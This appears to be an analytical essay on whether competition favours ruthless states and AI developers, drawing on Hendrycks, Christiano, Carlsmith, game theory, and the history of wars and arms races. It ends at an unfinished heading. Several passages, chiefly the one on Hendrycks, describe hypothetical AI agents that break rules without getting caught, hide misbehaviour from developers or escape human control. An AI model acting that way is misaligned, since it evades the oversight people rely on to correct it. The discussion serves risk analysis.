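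In his view, an innovation spreads among societies if it makes them more powerful, whether or not it improves anyone's life. He calls this process "simply indifferent" to human welfare, not hostile, because a strong society also has to feed its people and keep order. He does not think the process explains all of history. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty spread because people wanted them.

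The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a version of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states to firms in a market. Firms that keep losing money go bankrupt, so the survivors look as if they had all planned well, even if some were just lucky. States that neglect their defence risk a similar end, and other states copy the most successful state's methods.

Waltz also observed that states die much less often than firms. If few states disappear, competition must shape them mainly by leading them to imitate successful states. Under Waltz's theory, then, states would copy ruthlessness only if it succeeded, and they would copy a careful state if it kept coming out ahead.

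### Companies and AI systems

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the argument to almost every kind of competition in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers install one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. The other farmers have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

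Alexander thinks this happens wherever competitors can sacrifice something they value for an advantage. Some will, and the rest must follow or fail. They end up in the same relative positions, but all have lost what they sacrificed. He names four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to give customers what they want, and agreements among the competitors. He feared that advanced technology would weaken most of these.

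In both versions the competitors are people or groups of people. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, applies the argument to the AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and traits that affect how widely something spreads. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Companies give their agents different goals and limits, developers build new systems from old ones, and companies with weaker designs copy better ones.

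He imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely commit a crime, but when a crime would be profitable, it has an option that the first one lacks. Companies with more successful agents grow. They also check their agents less, because supervising a system that has made no mistakes for months looks like a waste of money.

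Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, but they need not have selfish feelings or intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AI's influence to the detriment of humans. A system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors would count as selfish, because people would have less control over those successors.

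Extra options often don't help an actor when other people can see them, and the argument's weak point is its assumption that they always do. For example, a bank lends to a company because a court can make the company repay, so a company that no court could compel to repay would struggle to borrow. Developers also select against agents that misbehave, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Hendrycks could reply that developers can reject only the systems they catch misbehaving, so the systems that hide it best will remain.

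Selection among AI systems could also work against selection among states. A state whose AI systems pursued their own goals would compete poorly, however lax its rules. An army wins battles partly because its soldiers obey orders, and a ruthless government might be very strict with its AI for the same reason.

### Selection and adaptation

The argument combines selection, in which competitors keep their character and the less constrained ones win more often, with adaptation, in which competitors change their character under pressure. Schmookler's conquered and fleeing tribes lose through selection, while the tribe that arms itself adapts. The fish farmers also adapt, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

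Selection and adaptation may need different remedies. If selection is the problem, a government could help by giving the most careful developer more chips. Under adaptation, that developer might become less careful as the race went on, even with the extra chips. An agreement to restore constraints would have a better chance in that case, because competitors that had given them up reluctantly would want them back.

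### A race with three competitors

A small example shows how much selection can do by itself. Three equally able competitors race to build an AI system. Constraints cost A nothing, B 20 percent of its speed and C 40 percent. If *s* is the share of its speed that a competitor gives up, its chance of winning is proportional to

(1 − s)^r

where *r* is the sharpness of the contest.

| | r = 1 | r = 5 |
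|---|---|---|
| A wins (no constraint) | 42 percent | 71 percent |
| B wins (gives up 20 percent) | 33 percent | 23 percent |
| C wins (gives up 40 percent) | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| Expected constraint of the winner | 17 percent | 7 percent |

The last row weights each competitor's constraint by its chance of winning. On average, the three competitors give up 20 percent of their speed, and the winner of the blunt contest gives up only slightly less. Even C wins that contest a quarter of the time. In the sharp contest, A will probably win.

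This example assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If C alone drops all its constraints, its chance of winning rises from 25 to 36 percent in the blunt contest and from 6 to 43 percent in the sharp one. A sharper contest therefore strengthens the pressure to adapt as well as the effect of selection. If B does the same, each competitor has a one-in-three chance and the winner is completely unconstrained, so adaptation can produce the feared result even in a contest too blunt for selection to matter much.

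Repeating a blunt contest has the same effect as making it sharper. Suppose the three are companies that start with equal shares of a market, and each grows in proportion to its speed in every round. After one round their shares are 42, 33 and 25 percent. After five rounds they are 71, 23 and 6 percent, the same as in a single contest with r = 5, because multiplying by (1 − s) five times is the same as multiplying by (1 − s)^5. After 20 rounds A has 99 percent of the market.

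This is why selection should worry people more among AI systems than among great powers. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems could eventually go through many generations in minutes, which would give even tiny advantages time to accumulate. The United States and China may race only once, and a single contest between two or three competitors isn't evolution. Its result could depend much more on chip supplies or luck than on anyone's scruples.

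### What has to be true

The example works only because each constraint slows development. In reality, some safety work makes a product better, and it isn't obvious which competitor is the least constrained. American developers have to deal with courts and with residents who oppose data centres nearby. Chinese developers are short of chips, and their government requires chatbots to respect the Communist Party's political line, a constraint that few people outside China would call moral. A competitor with few constraints on its speed also isn't necessarily ruthless in other ways. A company could skip safety tests out of optimism and then share its product generously.

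The argument also requires the contest to be sharp, or repeated many times. Nobody has measured *r* for the AI race. Developers that trail the leader by months have stayed in business, which suggests the contest has been fairly blunt so far. It could become much sharper if AI takes over AI research.

The argument assumes that ability does not rise with constraint. Suppose B is careful and also 30 percent more able than the others, perhaps because good researchers prefer to work there. Its effective speed is then 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, slightly more than A's. With r = 5, B wins 53 percent of the time and A 44 percent, so the sharp contest now favours a constrained competitor. Differences in resources can matter even more. A developer with ten times its rival's compute could spend a fifth of it on safety and still have eight times the rival's total for everything else. The argument is therefore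 most persuasive when the competitors are nearly equal in ability and resources.

Finally, the argument holds only if the winner keeps behaving as it did during the race. A government might set aside its scruples to win and restore them afterwards. It could bring back privacy laws or public hearings, though officials used to working without them might resist. But if it had skipped the work of aligning its AI, it might be unable to recover, because it would no longer control the systems. A competitor that behaved well while it needed allies might also behave badly once it had no rivals.

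### Whether good actors can copy the ruthless

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an assumption that, if true, would remove most of the selection pressure. It holds that whatever strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. By influence he means "flexible influence", such as money, compute and political power, which is useful for almost any purpose.

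The name comes from a mathematical proof about games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

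The usual illustration is a contest between someone who wants to fill the world with happiness and a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, so they should behave the same way until one of them has won, and good values would not be a handicap in the contest.

This answers the claim that ruthless actors win, but competition could still make every actor ruthless. If lying and bullying are winning strategies, a good actor can keep up only by lying and bullying too. It would have to put off acting on its values until after the race, and then follow through.

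Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that strategy-stealing should be treated as a goal rather than an assumption. He argued that an AI under human control has to respect people's wishes, including their mistakes, so it might be unable to use a strategy too subtle for them to understand, even though an uncontrolled AI could. Christiano replied that the owners needn't choose every step. Someone could tell an AI to make money and leave them in charge of it, without deciding which business to go into. But he shared some of Dai's worry, because he thought people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI when it seemed like a good idea at the time.

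An actor that cares about the present will spend some of its resources now, while a more patient rival that cares only about the distant future will invest everything. Christiano expected the first actor to suffer only a one-time loss. Suppose a group has 60 percent of the world's resources and its rival has 40 percent. If the group spends a tenth of its resources today and then invests as heavily as its rival, its share falls to about 57 percent and stays there.

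The result is different if the spending never stops. Suppose resources grow by 20 percent a year when their owner reinvests all the income, but the group keeps spending a tenth of its income, so its resources grow by 18 percent. Its share is 56 percent after ten years and slightly less than half after 25. Governments are closer to this case, because their citizens need schools and hospitals every year. But the loss would be small over the few years in which people expect the AI race to be decided.

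### Where copying fails

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" He argued that "Meditations on Moloch" fails to separate two problems. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards, as on Alexander's lake. Agreement can solve this, at least in principle, because every competitor would welcome it. The second, harder problem arises if good values are a disadvantage in themselves. The side with worse values then gains from the contest and has no reason to agree to end it.

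His extreme example is a civilisation of "locusts", which value growth for its own sake and might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Even the paperclip machine wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. No deal could persuade the locusts to slow down, since burning resources as fast as possible is what they want.

States are not locusts, but several of Carlsmith's other examples could apply to them:

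- A state that refuses to lie, steal or kill can't use strategies that depend on doing so.
- The most competitive strategy may itself cause the suffering or tyranny that a good state is trying to prevent.
- A good state has vulnerable people to protect. In a nuclear crisis, a government that cares about its cities may have to back down before one that doesn't.
- It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.
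- A state that never stops to ask whether it is making a mistake can move faster than one that does.

 

Even a callous government needs its cities for its own power, so having people to protect is probably less of a disadvantage in competition between real states than in theory.

Carlsmith acknowledged to a questioner that he could choose opponents that suited his case. Bad actors have handicaps too, and the ones that actually appear may not have an advantage. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Similarly, the state that builds AI fastest might be bad at keeping allies it could later need.

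He expects that people will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but he thinks human values could still direct what the AI does. In the same way, parents who hire a guard for their children still decide whom the guard protects.

### Whether competition favours cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that fierce competition doesn't have to destroy everything except the drive to win. Plankton compete intensely for the same sunlight, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that the more common a species becomes, the more other species gain by evolving ways to beat it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

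John Maynard Smith and George Price described a simple case in 1973. When two animals want the same food, "hawks" fight for it and "doves" share it or give way. Say the food is worth 2 points and losing a fight costs 10. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2, and a dove that meets a dove gets 1 on average. A dove that meets a hawk gets nothing, but two hawks lose 4 each on average. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

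hawk: 2 − 6p

dove: 1 − p

Hawks and doves do equally well when hawks make up 20 percent of the population (p = 0.2). Hawks do better and spread when their share is lower, but do worse when it is higher because they meet each other more often. Selection therefore leaves most of the population peaceful.

In the hawk-dove game, hawks become less successful because they are injured in their own fights. The worst risk in the AI race doesn't put reckless developers at a similar disadvantage, because a catastrophe caused by one of them would harm careful developers just as much. A smaller accident that harmed only the reckless developer would give careful developers an advantage.

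Millidge mainly argues that cooperation is a powerful way to compete. A group whose members trust one another can beat individuals who don't, and he thinks kindness, duty and a sense of justice evolved largely because they hold groups together and deter cheats. If so, AI systems that compete with one another might develop similar traits.

He also lists reasons why they might not. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it might not need such rules. An AI much stronger than the others would also need partners less, though it would have to be stronger than all of them combined to need none. On the other hand, AI systems that could read one another's internal states might find it almost impossible to cheat.

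Even if Millidge is right, the cooperation might not include everyone. People cooperate on an enormous scale and still treat farm animals badly, because the animals have nothing to bargain with. Competition between groups can also make members kinder to each other and crueller to outsiders. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the most ruthless state will win, since such a state would struggle to keep allies and honest officials, but a much weaker reason to expect the winner to treat the losers well.

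### Ending the contest with one winner

If competition wears down good values more the longer it lasts, it might be better for someone to win early. Alexander concluded this in "Meditations on Moloch". He hoped for a superintelligence with human values that would watch over the world like a gardener and keep destructive competition from returning. Hendrycks imagines a similar case in which a company, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI, makes it benevolent, and sells it at a price that discourages others from building their own. He considers this highly improbable.

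In the three-competitor example with r = 1, a single decisive round gives B and C a combined 58 percent chance of winning, whereas after 20 rounds of continued competition they have only 1 percent of the market. Ending the competition early is still a gamble, because there is a 42 percent chance that A takes everything and leaves B and C with no influence. It also helps much less if the contest is already sharp, because A then wins the first round 71 percent of the time.

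A permanent winner would also make its mistakes permanent. No rival would be left to show that another way worked better, and people who disliked its rule would have nowhere to go. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but he finds the means frightening. A ruler might have to restrict technology, population growth and military power everywhere to stop more competitive rivals from ever emerging, and an attempt to do this well could end in stagnation or tyranny.

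Millidge expects the winner's values to drift without competition, mostly in directions nobody wanted. Selection would also continue inside the winning state. Schmookler applies his argument to individuals such as Stalin, who rose because they were good at gaining power within their own society. Such a person could take over a world government even if it had no foreign rivals.

Selection among states can also weaken even if no single state wins. In *Better Human Story 5*, Schmookler proposes that states reduce and eventually eliminate the anarchy between them, so that a weak society can still be safe. Partial progress would help, because a state that can survive without matching its rivals is under less pressure to imitate them. Nuclear deterrence already gives nine states some of this safety, although each had to build nuclear weapons to get it.

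## What history shows about constrained and unconstrained competitors

Since 1815, democracies have won far more wars than they have lost. A dictator can plan in secret, silence critics and sacrifice lives without facing an election, and observers from Thucydides to John F. Kennedy worried that this put democracies at a disadvantage. But if ruthlessness gave states a large advantage over their rivals, dictatorships should have beaten democracies in most of their wars.

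### How often democracies win wars

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, put the democracies' share of victories at more than three-quarters. Their data contain 197 entries, each for one country's part in one war, and distinguish the countries that started a war from the countries they attacked:

| | Won as initiator | Won as target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 93 percent (14 of 15) | 63 percent (12 of 19) |
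| Mixed regimes | 58 percent (21 of 36) | 40 percent (18 of 45) |
| Dictatorships | 60 percent (21 of 35) | 34 percent (16 of 47) |

The same two political scientists had found a similar pattern in their 1998 article *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, though the link between democracy and victory was weaker for countries that were attacked.

In the book, Reiter and Stam trace democracies' victories to the need for public consent. Elected leaders are likely to lose office if they lose a war, so they mostly start wars they expect to win. Soldiers from societies that value the individual also show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam reject two other popular explanations: that democracies are richer and that they come to one another's rescue. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) also credits better information, because a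 free press can expose a bad plan and generals who don't fear punishment give more honest advice.

The 93 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a government can win nearly all the wars it starts just by picking ones it is likely to win. Suppose the wars a government could start have chances of victory spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A government that attacks only when its chance is above 86 percent will win 93 percent of its wars. One that is equally good at fighting but attacks whenever its chance is above 20 percent will win 60 percent.

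The figures for targets are more relevant to the AI race, since a state that feels forced to compete can't wait for better odds. Democracies also did better as targets, although 19 cases is a small sample.

### What Desch and Downes dispute

In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) argues that a country's type of government hardly matters in war. In his count, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71 percent, but he thinks many of these wars were unfair tests. The Allied victory over Nazi Germany counts as a success for democracy, although for most of the war about 85 percent of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. Japan faced enemies with 13 times its iron and steel production. When Germany fought France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands on roughly equal terms in 1940, the democracies lost within weeks.

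Desch sets aside wars with very unequal sides, victories that democracies owed mainly to undemocratic allies, and other doubtful cases. The more democratic side won 12 of the 21 "fair fights" that remain. If coin tosses decided every war, the more democratic side would win at least 12 about a third of the time, so the result is no evidence of an advantage. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because a side with a 71 percent chance of winning each war would win 12 or fewer of 21 about one time in eight.

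Reiter and Stam object in *Fair Fights or Food Fights?* (2003), an exchange between Desch and his critics, that cutting so many cases skewed his results. Desch's own statistics give them some support. When he removed the unfair fights and corrected what he saw as errors, the estimated effect of democracy barely changed, from 0.0359 to 0.0364. It stopped being statistically significant because the number of entries fell from 197 to 34, which more than doubled the margin of error.

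Desch's doubts about the cause are harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States account for 75 percent of the victories by the most democratic states, so something else about those three countries might explain the pattern. Britain is rich and protected by the sea. It has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648, many of them long before it was a democracy, while France has won 58 percent. Wealth and safety could help a country both become democratic and win wars.

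Alexander Downes, another political scientist, pointed out in 2009 that Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw. When he included them, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. He also studied Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight in Vietnam, which Johnson made knowing the odds were poor. Reiter concedes that Vietnam may be an exception but, like Downes, considers it unusual.

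The claim that democracy itself causes victory is therefore unproven. But Desch also rejects the claim that democracies are especially bad at war, and dictatorships don't come out ahead in the wars he treats as fair fights. This counts against any general rule that the least constrained state wins.

The record may not hold against China. Noahpinion's *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war* points out that for most of this period the world's strongest economy was a democracy that could arm its allies. By the blog's estimate, China now manufactures about as much as the United States and all its democratic allies combined.

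### How limits on a ruler can make a state stronger

Governments, like companies, find it easier to borrow if they can't break their promises. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped payments on more than £1 million that he owed to London bankers, and they could do little about it. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and supervised royal spending, and many of the government's lenders had influence there. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this made the state's promise to repay believable. People were now willing to lend much more, so government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

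To see how much trust is worth, suppose a lender wants a return of 4 percent and thinks there is a chance *q* of losing the whole loan within a year. The lender will ask for an interest rate *r* such that

(1 − q)(1 + r) = 1.04

If *q*, the yearly chance of default, is 10 percent, the interest rate is about 15.6 percent, and if *q* is 1 percent, the rate is about 5.1 percent. A king who can pay £1 million a year in interest can therefore borrow about £6.4 million if lenders distrust him and nearly £20 million if they trust him, so taking away his power to default roughly triples the amount he can borrow for a war.

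Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, apply this argument to long rivalries. France had about four times England's population in 1689, when the two countries began a series of wars that lasted until 1815. But French kings defaulted repeatedly and paid more than England to borrow, and a financial crisis helped cause the revolution of 1789. Schultz and Weingast also study the Cold War, another long rivalry, which the more liberal side won. These examples are less independent than they look, since Britain and the United States were on the winning side in most of them.

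The advantage also took a long time to develop. The English government still paid 14 percent on a loan in 1693 and didn't borrow at 3 percent until the 1730s. The advantage may not apply to the present rivalry. In 2025 China's government paid less than 2 percent on ten-year bonds, while the American government paid about 4 percent, partly because China limits how much of their savings citizens can move abroad.

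Restraint can also help a state find allies, or at least avoid making enemies. In January 1917 Germany decided to drop its limits on submarine warfare and sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. Its naval staff predicted that this would make Britain ask for peace within five months. Instead, the United States, the world's largest economy, entered the war against Germany in April, provoked by the sinkings and by Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico.

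A government that has to tolerate criticism may also correct its mistakes sooner. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, the House of Commons debated Neville Chamberlain's conduct of the war for two days, and he resigned two days later. Nobody in Germany could remove Hitler after the defeat at Stalingrad. In an article quoted by Noahpinion, Reiter and Stam describe reports that Vladimir Putin's generals hid the poor state of the Russian army from him before he invaded Ukraine.

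Democracies lose much of this benefit when they act in secret. Reiter and Stam argue that democracies behave more like other states in covert operations and are more likely to attempt ones that are bound to fail. A secret government project to build superintelligence would have the same weakness, because the people best placed to spot a mistake might not know about the project.

### The Anglo-German naval race

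In 1898 Germany began to build a fleet that could challenge Britain's. Germany's government was less accountable than Britain's, since the chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had the building schedule written into law to make it hard for later parliaments to cut.

The British government needed Parliament's support every year, but this didn't slow its shipbuilding. In 1909 the navy asked for six new dreadnought battleships and some ministers wanted four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government agreed to build eight. It raised taxes on the rich to help pay for them. Germany's federal government was less accountable, but it struggled to raise such taxes because landowners and the German states resisted.

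By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17. Britain's lead let it blockade Germany, which caused severe shortages, but that lead neither prevented the war nor ended it quickly. The race had also encouraged Britain to settle its disputes with France and Russia, which weakened Germany's diplomatic position.

At the battle of Jutland in 1916, crews on British battlecruisers also took a shortcut. To fire faster, they had stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left protective doors open. Three of the ships blew up, killing about 3,300 men, more than half of the British dead. Many historians blame these practices for the explosions. Britain kept control of the sea because it still had enough ships after these losses.

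### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test, American officials debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Most of its members hoped that American restraint would set an example. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Soviet programme, which the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria ran partly with prison labour, had no comparable debate.

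The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a design comparable to the American one in November 1955. The United States, the more constrained state, was three years ahead. The American debate over whether to build the bomb caused little delay, because the design under debate didn't work and scientists didn't find one that did until 1951.

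The lead didn't allow the United States to dictate to the Soviet Union, any more than its earlier monopoly on atomic bombs had. It also isn't clear that the United States needed to hurry. Herbert York, who had run an American weapons laboratory, later argued that it could have waited for a Soviet test and still responded in time, because it had far more atomic bombs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. Both could be right, because restraint might have been safe for the United States without persuading the Soviet Union to stop.

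Neither programme was careful by later standards. In March 1954 American scientists tested a bomb in the Pacific that they expected to produce about 6 megatons. It produced 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The mistake mostly harmed people who had no part in the race. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

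### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines.

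The Soviet biological weapons program is the clearest case in which the less constrained side led. For nearly two decades, the Soviet Union was far ahead in a field that its main rival, the United States, had left. Western governments suspected that the Soviets were violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

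The Soviet Union gained almost nothing from its lead in biological weapons. Weapons that a government denies having can't deter anyone, and using them would have risked nuclear retaliation. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, reportedly because workers had failed to replace a filter, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme may be a poor guide to AI, since a state could get rich from a secret lead in AI without threatening anyone with it. But it does show that one side's restraint may not end a race, even when carrying on makes little sense.

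### When ruthlessness paid

Some historical examples also support the selection argument. The Chinese state of Qin, known for harsh laws and for promoting soldiers according to how many enemy heads they took, defeated the last of its six rivals in 221 BC. Those promotions also rewarded ability over noble birth, so cruelty wasn't Qin's only advantage. Its victory was about as close to winner-take-all as any contest between states has come. Qin's dynasty collapsed within 15 years, but its rivals never recovered for long, and the next dynasty kept much of Qin's system of government.

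European conquest doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. By 1914 European powers had taken control of most of Africa and much of Asia, often brutally. Several of the conquerors, including Britain and France, had elected parliaments, but accountability to voters did little to restrain them when the victims had no vote. Reiter and Stam conclude that democracies will start even wars of empire or genocide if the public consents.

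Stalin's forced industrialisation is probably the strongest case for ruthlessness. Soviet steel production rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940, and the country later did most of the fighting that defeated Germany. The government had seized grain from the countryside to feed the cities and pay for machinery, and more than 5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. But the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that the Soviet Union could have industrialised almost as fast without forcing peasants onto collective farms. Stalin's purge of his officers also left the army much less prepared for the German invasion. Mao Zedong tried forced industrialisation in 1958 and caused an even deadlier famine for little industrial gain, partly because local officials were afraid to report bad harvests.

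Democracies have often dropped their own limits when they thought they might lose. During the Second World War, Britain postponed its general election until 1945, and the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night. Statistics on war still count these countries as democracies, so some of the victories that seem to favour constraint were won by states that had dropped some of their limits. But many of the limits returned afterwards. British voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945, two months after the victory over Germany.

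### How far the record applies to AI

Three technology races are too few to establish a rule. In the two that both sides openly tried to win, the leader also had more of the resources the race required. Britain had the world's largest shipbuilding industry, and the United States had more laboratories and nuclear material than the Soviet Union. The less constrained side might have won if it had started with those advantages.

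Lists of wars also leave out countries that lost without fighting, so they miss some defeats of democracies. Czechoslovakia was a democracy in 1938, when Britain and France agreed to let Germany take its border regions. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the next March and met almost no resistance, a complete victory for the less scrupulous state. Nobody can study a race that destroyed everyone in it, so the fact that the hydrogen bomb race ended without a nuclear war doesn't prove the risk was small.

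The constraints in this evidence also differ from the ones that matter most in AI. Reiter and Stam's data measure how democratic a government is, not how thoroughly it tests its weapons. Voters can demand speed, as the British did in 1909, and a dictatorship that fears losing control might test its AI systems carefully. A finding that democracies win wars therefore doesn't show that cautious AI developers will win their race.

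Governments that tolerate criticism have often done well because they could learn from a defeat or an accident and try again. Britain's carelessness at Jutland and the Soviet Union's at Sverdlovsk mainly harmed the country responsible, and both countries survived. If an AI system escaped human control, every country might lose the chance to try again.

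## Preventive attack and sabotage against the leader

A state that is losing the AI race could attack the leader before the race is over. It could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, or start a wider war while it still had a good chance of winning it. Such an attack is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen.

### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

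War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should therefore be able to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes can't. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future power.

Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing something worth 1 point in each of six periods. If they fight now, the follower has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the winner keeps everything from then on. Each side loses half a point by fighting, whenever they fight. War now is therefore worth 6 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 3.1 points to the follower and 1.9 to the leader. If the leader gave the follower 55 percent in every period, the follower would get 3.3 points and the leader 2.7, so both would prefer this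 to war.

The follower attacks at once if its chance of winning will fall to 30 percent after the first period. A war in the second period would then be worth only 5 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1 point to the follower, so the leader could cut the follower's share from 55 to 20 percent and the follower would do no better by fighting. Even if the leader gives up everything in the first period, the follower can expect only 2 points in total, which is less than it would get by attacking at once.

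If *q* is the follower's later chance of winning, it prefers war now whenever

1 + 5q < 3.6

that is, whenever *q* is below 0.52. The cost of fighting drops out because it is the same at either date. A fall in the follower's chances from 60 to 51 percent would be enough to cause a war.

Neither side in this example has made a mistake or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon points out that the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Better intelligence wouldn't help, because the two sides already agree about the odds.

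Whether the follower attacks depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the follower's chances fell by 6 points each period, from 60 percent to 30, the leader could keep the peace by giving the follower 90 percent in the first period, 78 percent in the second and steadily less after that. Powell (2006) finds that several kinds of war share the same mechanism, a shift in power too large and sudden for the two sides to bargain over. An intelligence explosion could cause such a shift, but decades of gradual progress in AI probably wouldn't.

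If the follower would lose more than 2.6 points by fighting, it would rather take everything for one period and nothing afterwards than go to war. Any government that values its cities would lose far more than that in a nuclear war. The commitment problem is therefore a weak reason to expect all-out war between the United States and China, but a stronger reason to expect attacks that would harm the attacker less.

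Secrecy can also prevent a deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A leader with a new cyber weapon would have the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon would show its rival which flaws to repair. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

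Fearon's main example of preventive thinking is Germany in 1914. Its leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia couldn't credibly promise that, once stronger, it would stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans. He thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but wasn't enough to cause the First World War.

### Whether arms races lead to war

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

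Miller (2025) reviews the debate and describes serious problems with Wallace's method. Wallace multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth to get a single score, so a pair of countries with rates of 50 and 2 percent would score the same as a pair with rates of 10 and 10 percent, even though the first pair isn't really racing. He also counted the world wars as many separate wars, one for each pair of countries. When Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983, most of the effect disappeared.

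| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82 percent) | 3 of 71 (4 percent) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23 percent) | 9 of 73 (12 percent) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26 percent) | 17 of 204 (8 percent) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21 percent) | 180 of 2,229 (8 percent) |

If arms races made no difference, a gap as large as Diehl's would still appear by chance about 30 percent of the time, and one as large as the gap in the third row about 3 times in 10,000. The third row comes from Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), which found a link whichever measure of arms races she used. Removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. Miller's own figures also suggest a link, though he calls his measure of military build-ups provisional.

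All these studies look only at disputes that occurred, so they leave out any that arms races prevented and could make arms races look more dangerous than they are. For example, if 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't, racing might frighten most of the first group into keeping the peace, so that they have only 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars. The second group might have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. Disputes would then be three times as likely to become wars after an arms race, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

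In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is good evidence against the old idea that preparing for war keeps the peace. Benmelech and Monteiro are less pessimistic about military spending in general, but they find that even sharp increases deter only a little more.

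It is harder to show that arms races cause wars. Countries that expect to fight each other have a good reason to arm, so hostility could produce both the race and the war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to control for hostility and still found a link, though no statistical model can measure every source of hostility between two governments.

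An arms race is a warning sign of war, but nobody can use the record of past arms races to calculate the odds of a war between the United States and China. In Sample's data, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race didn't become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Most of the cases also involve armies and fleets, whereas private companies are building most of the AI.

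### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

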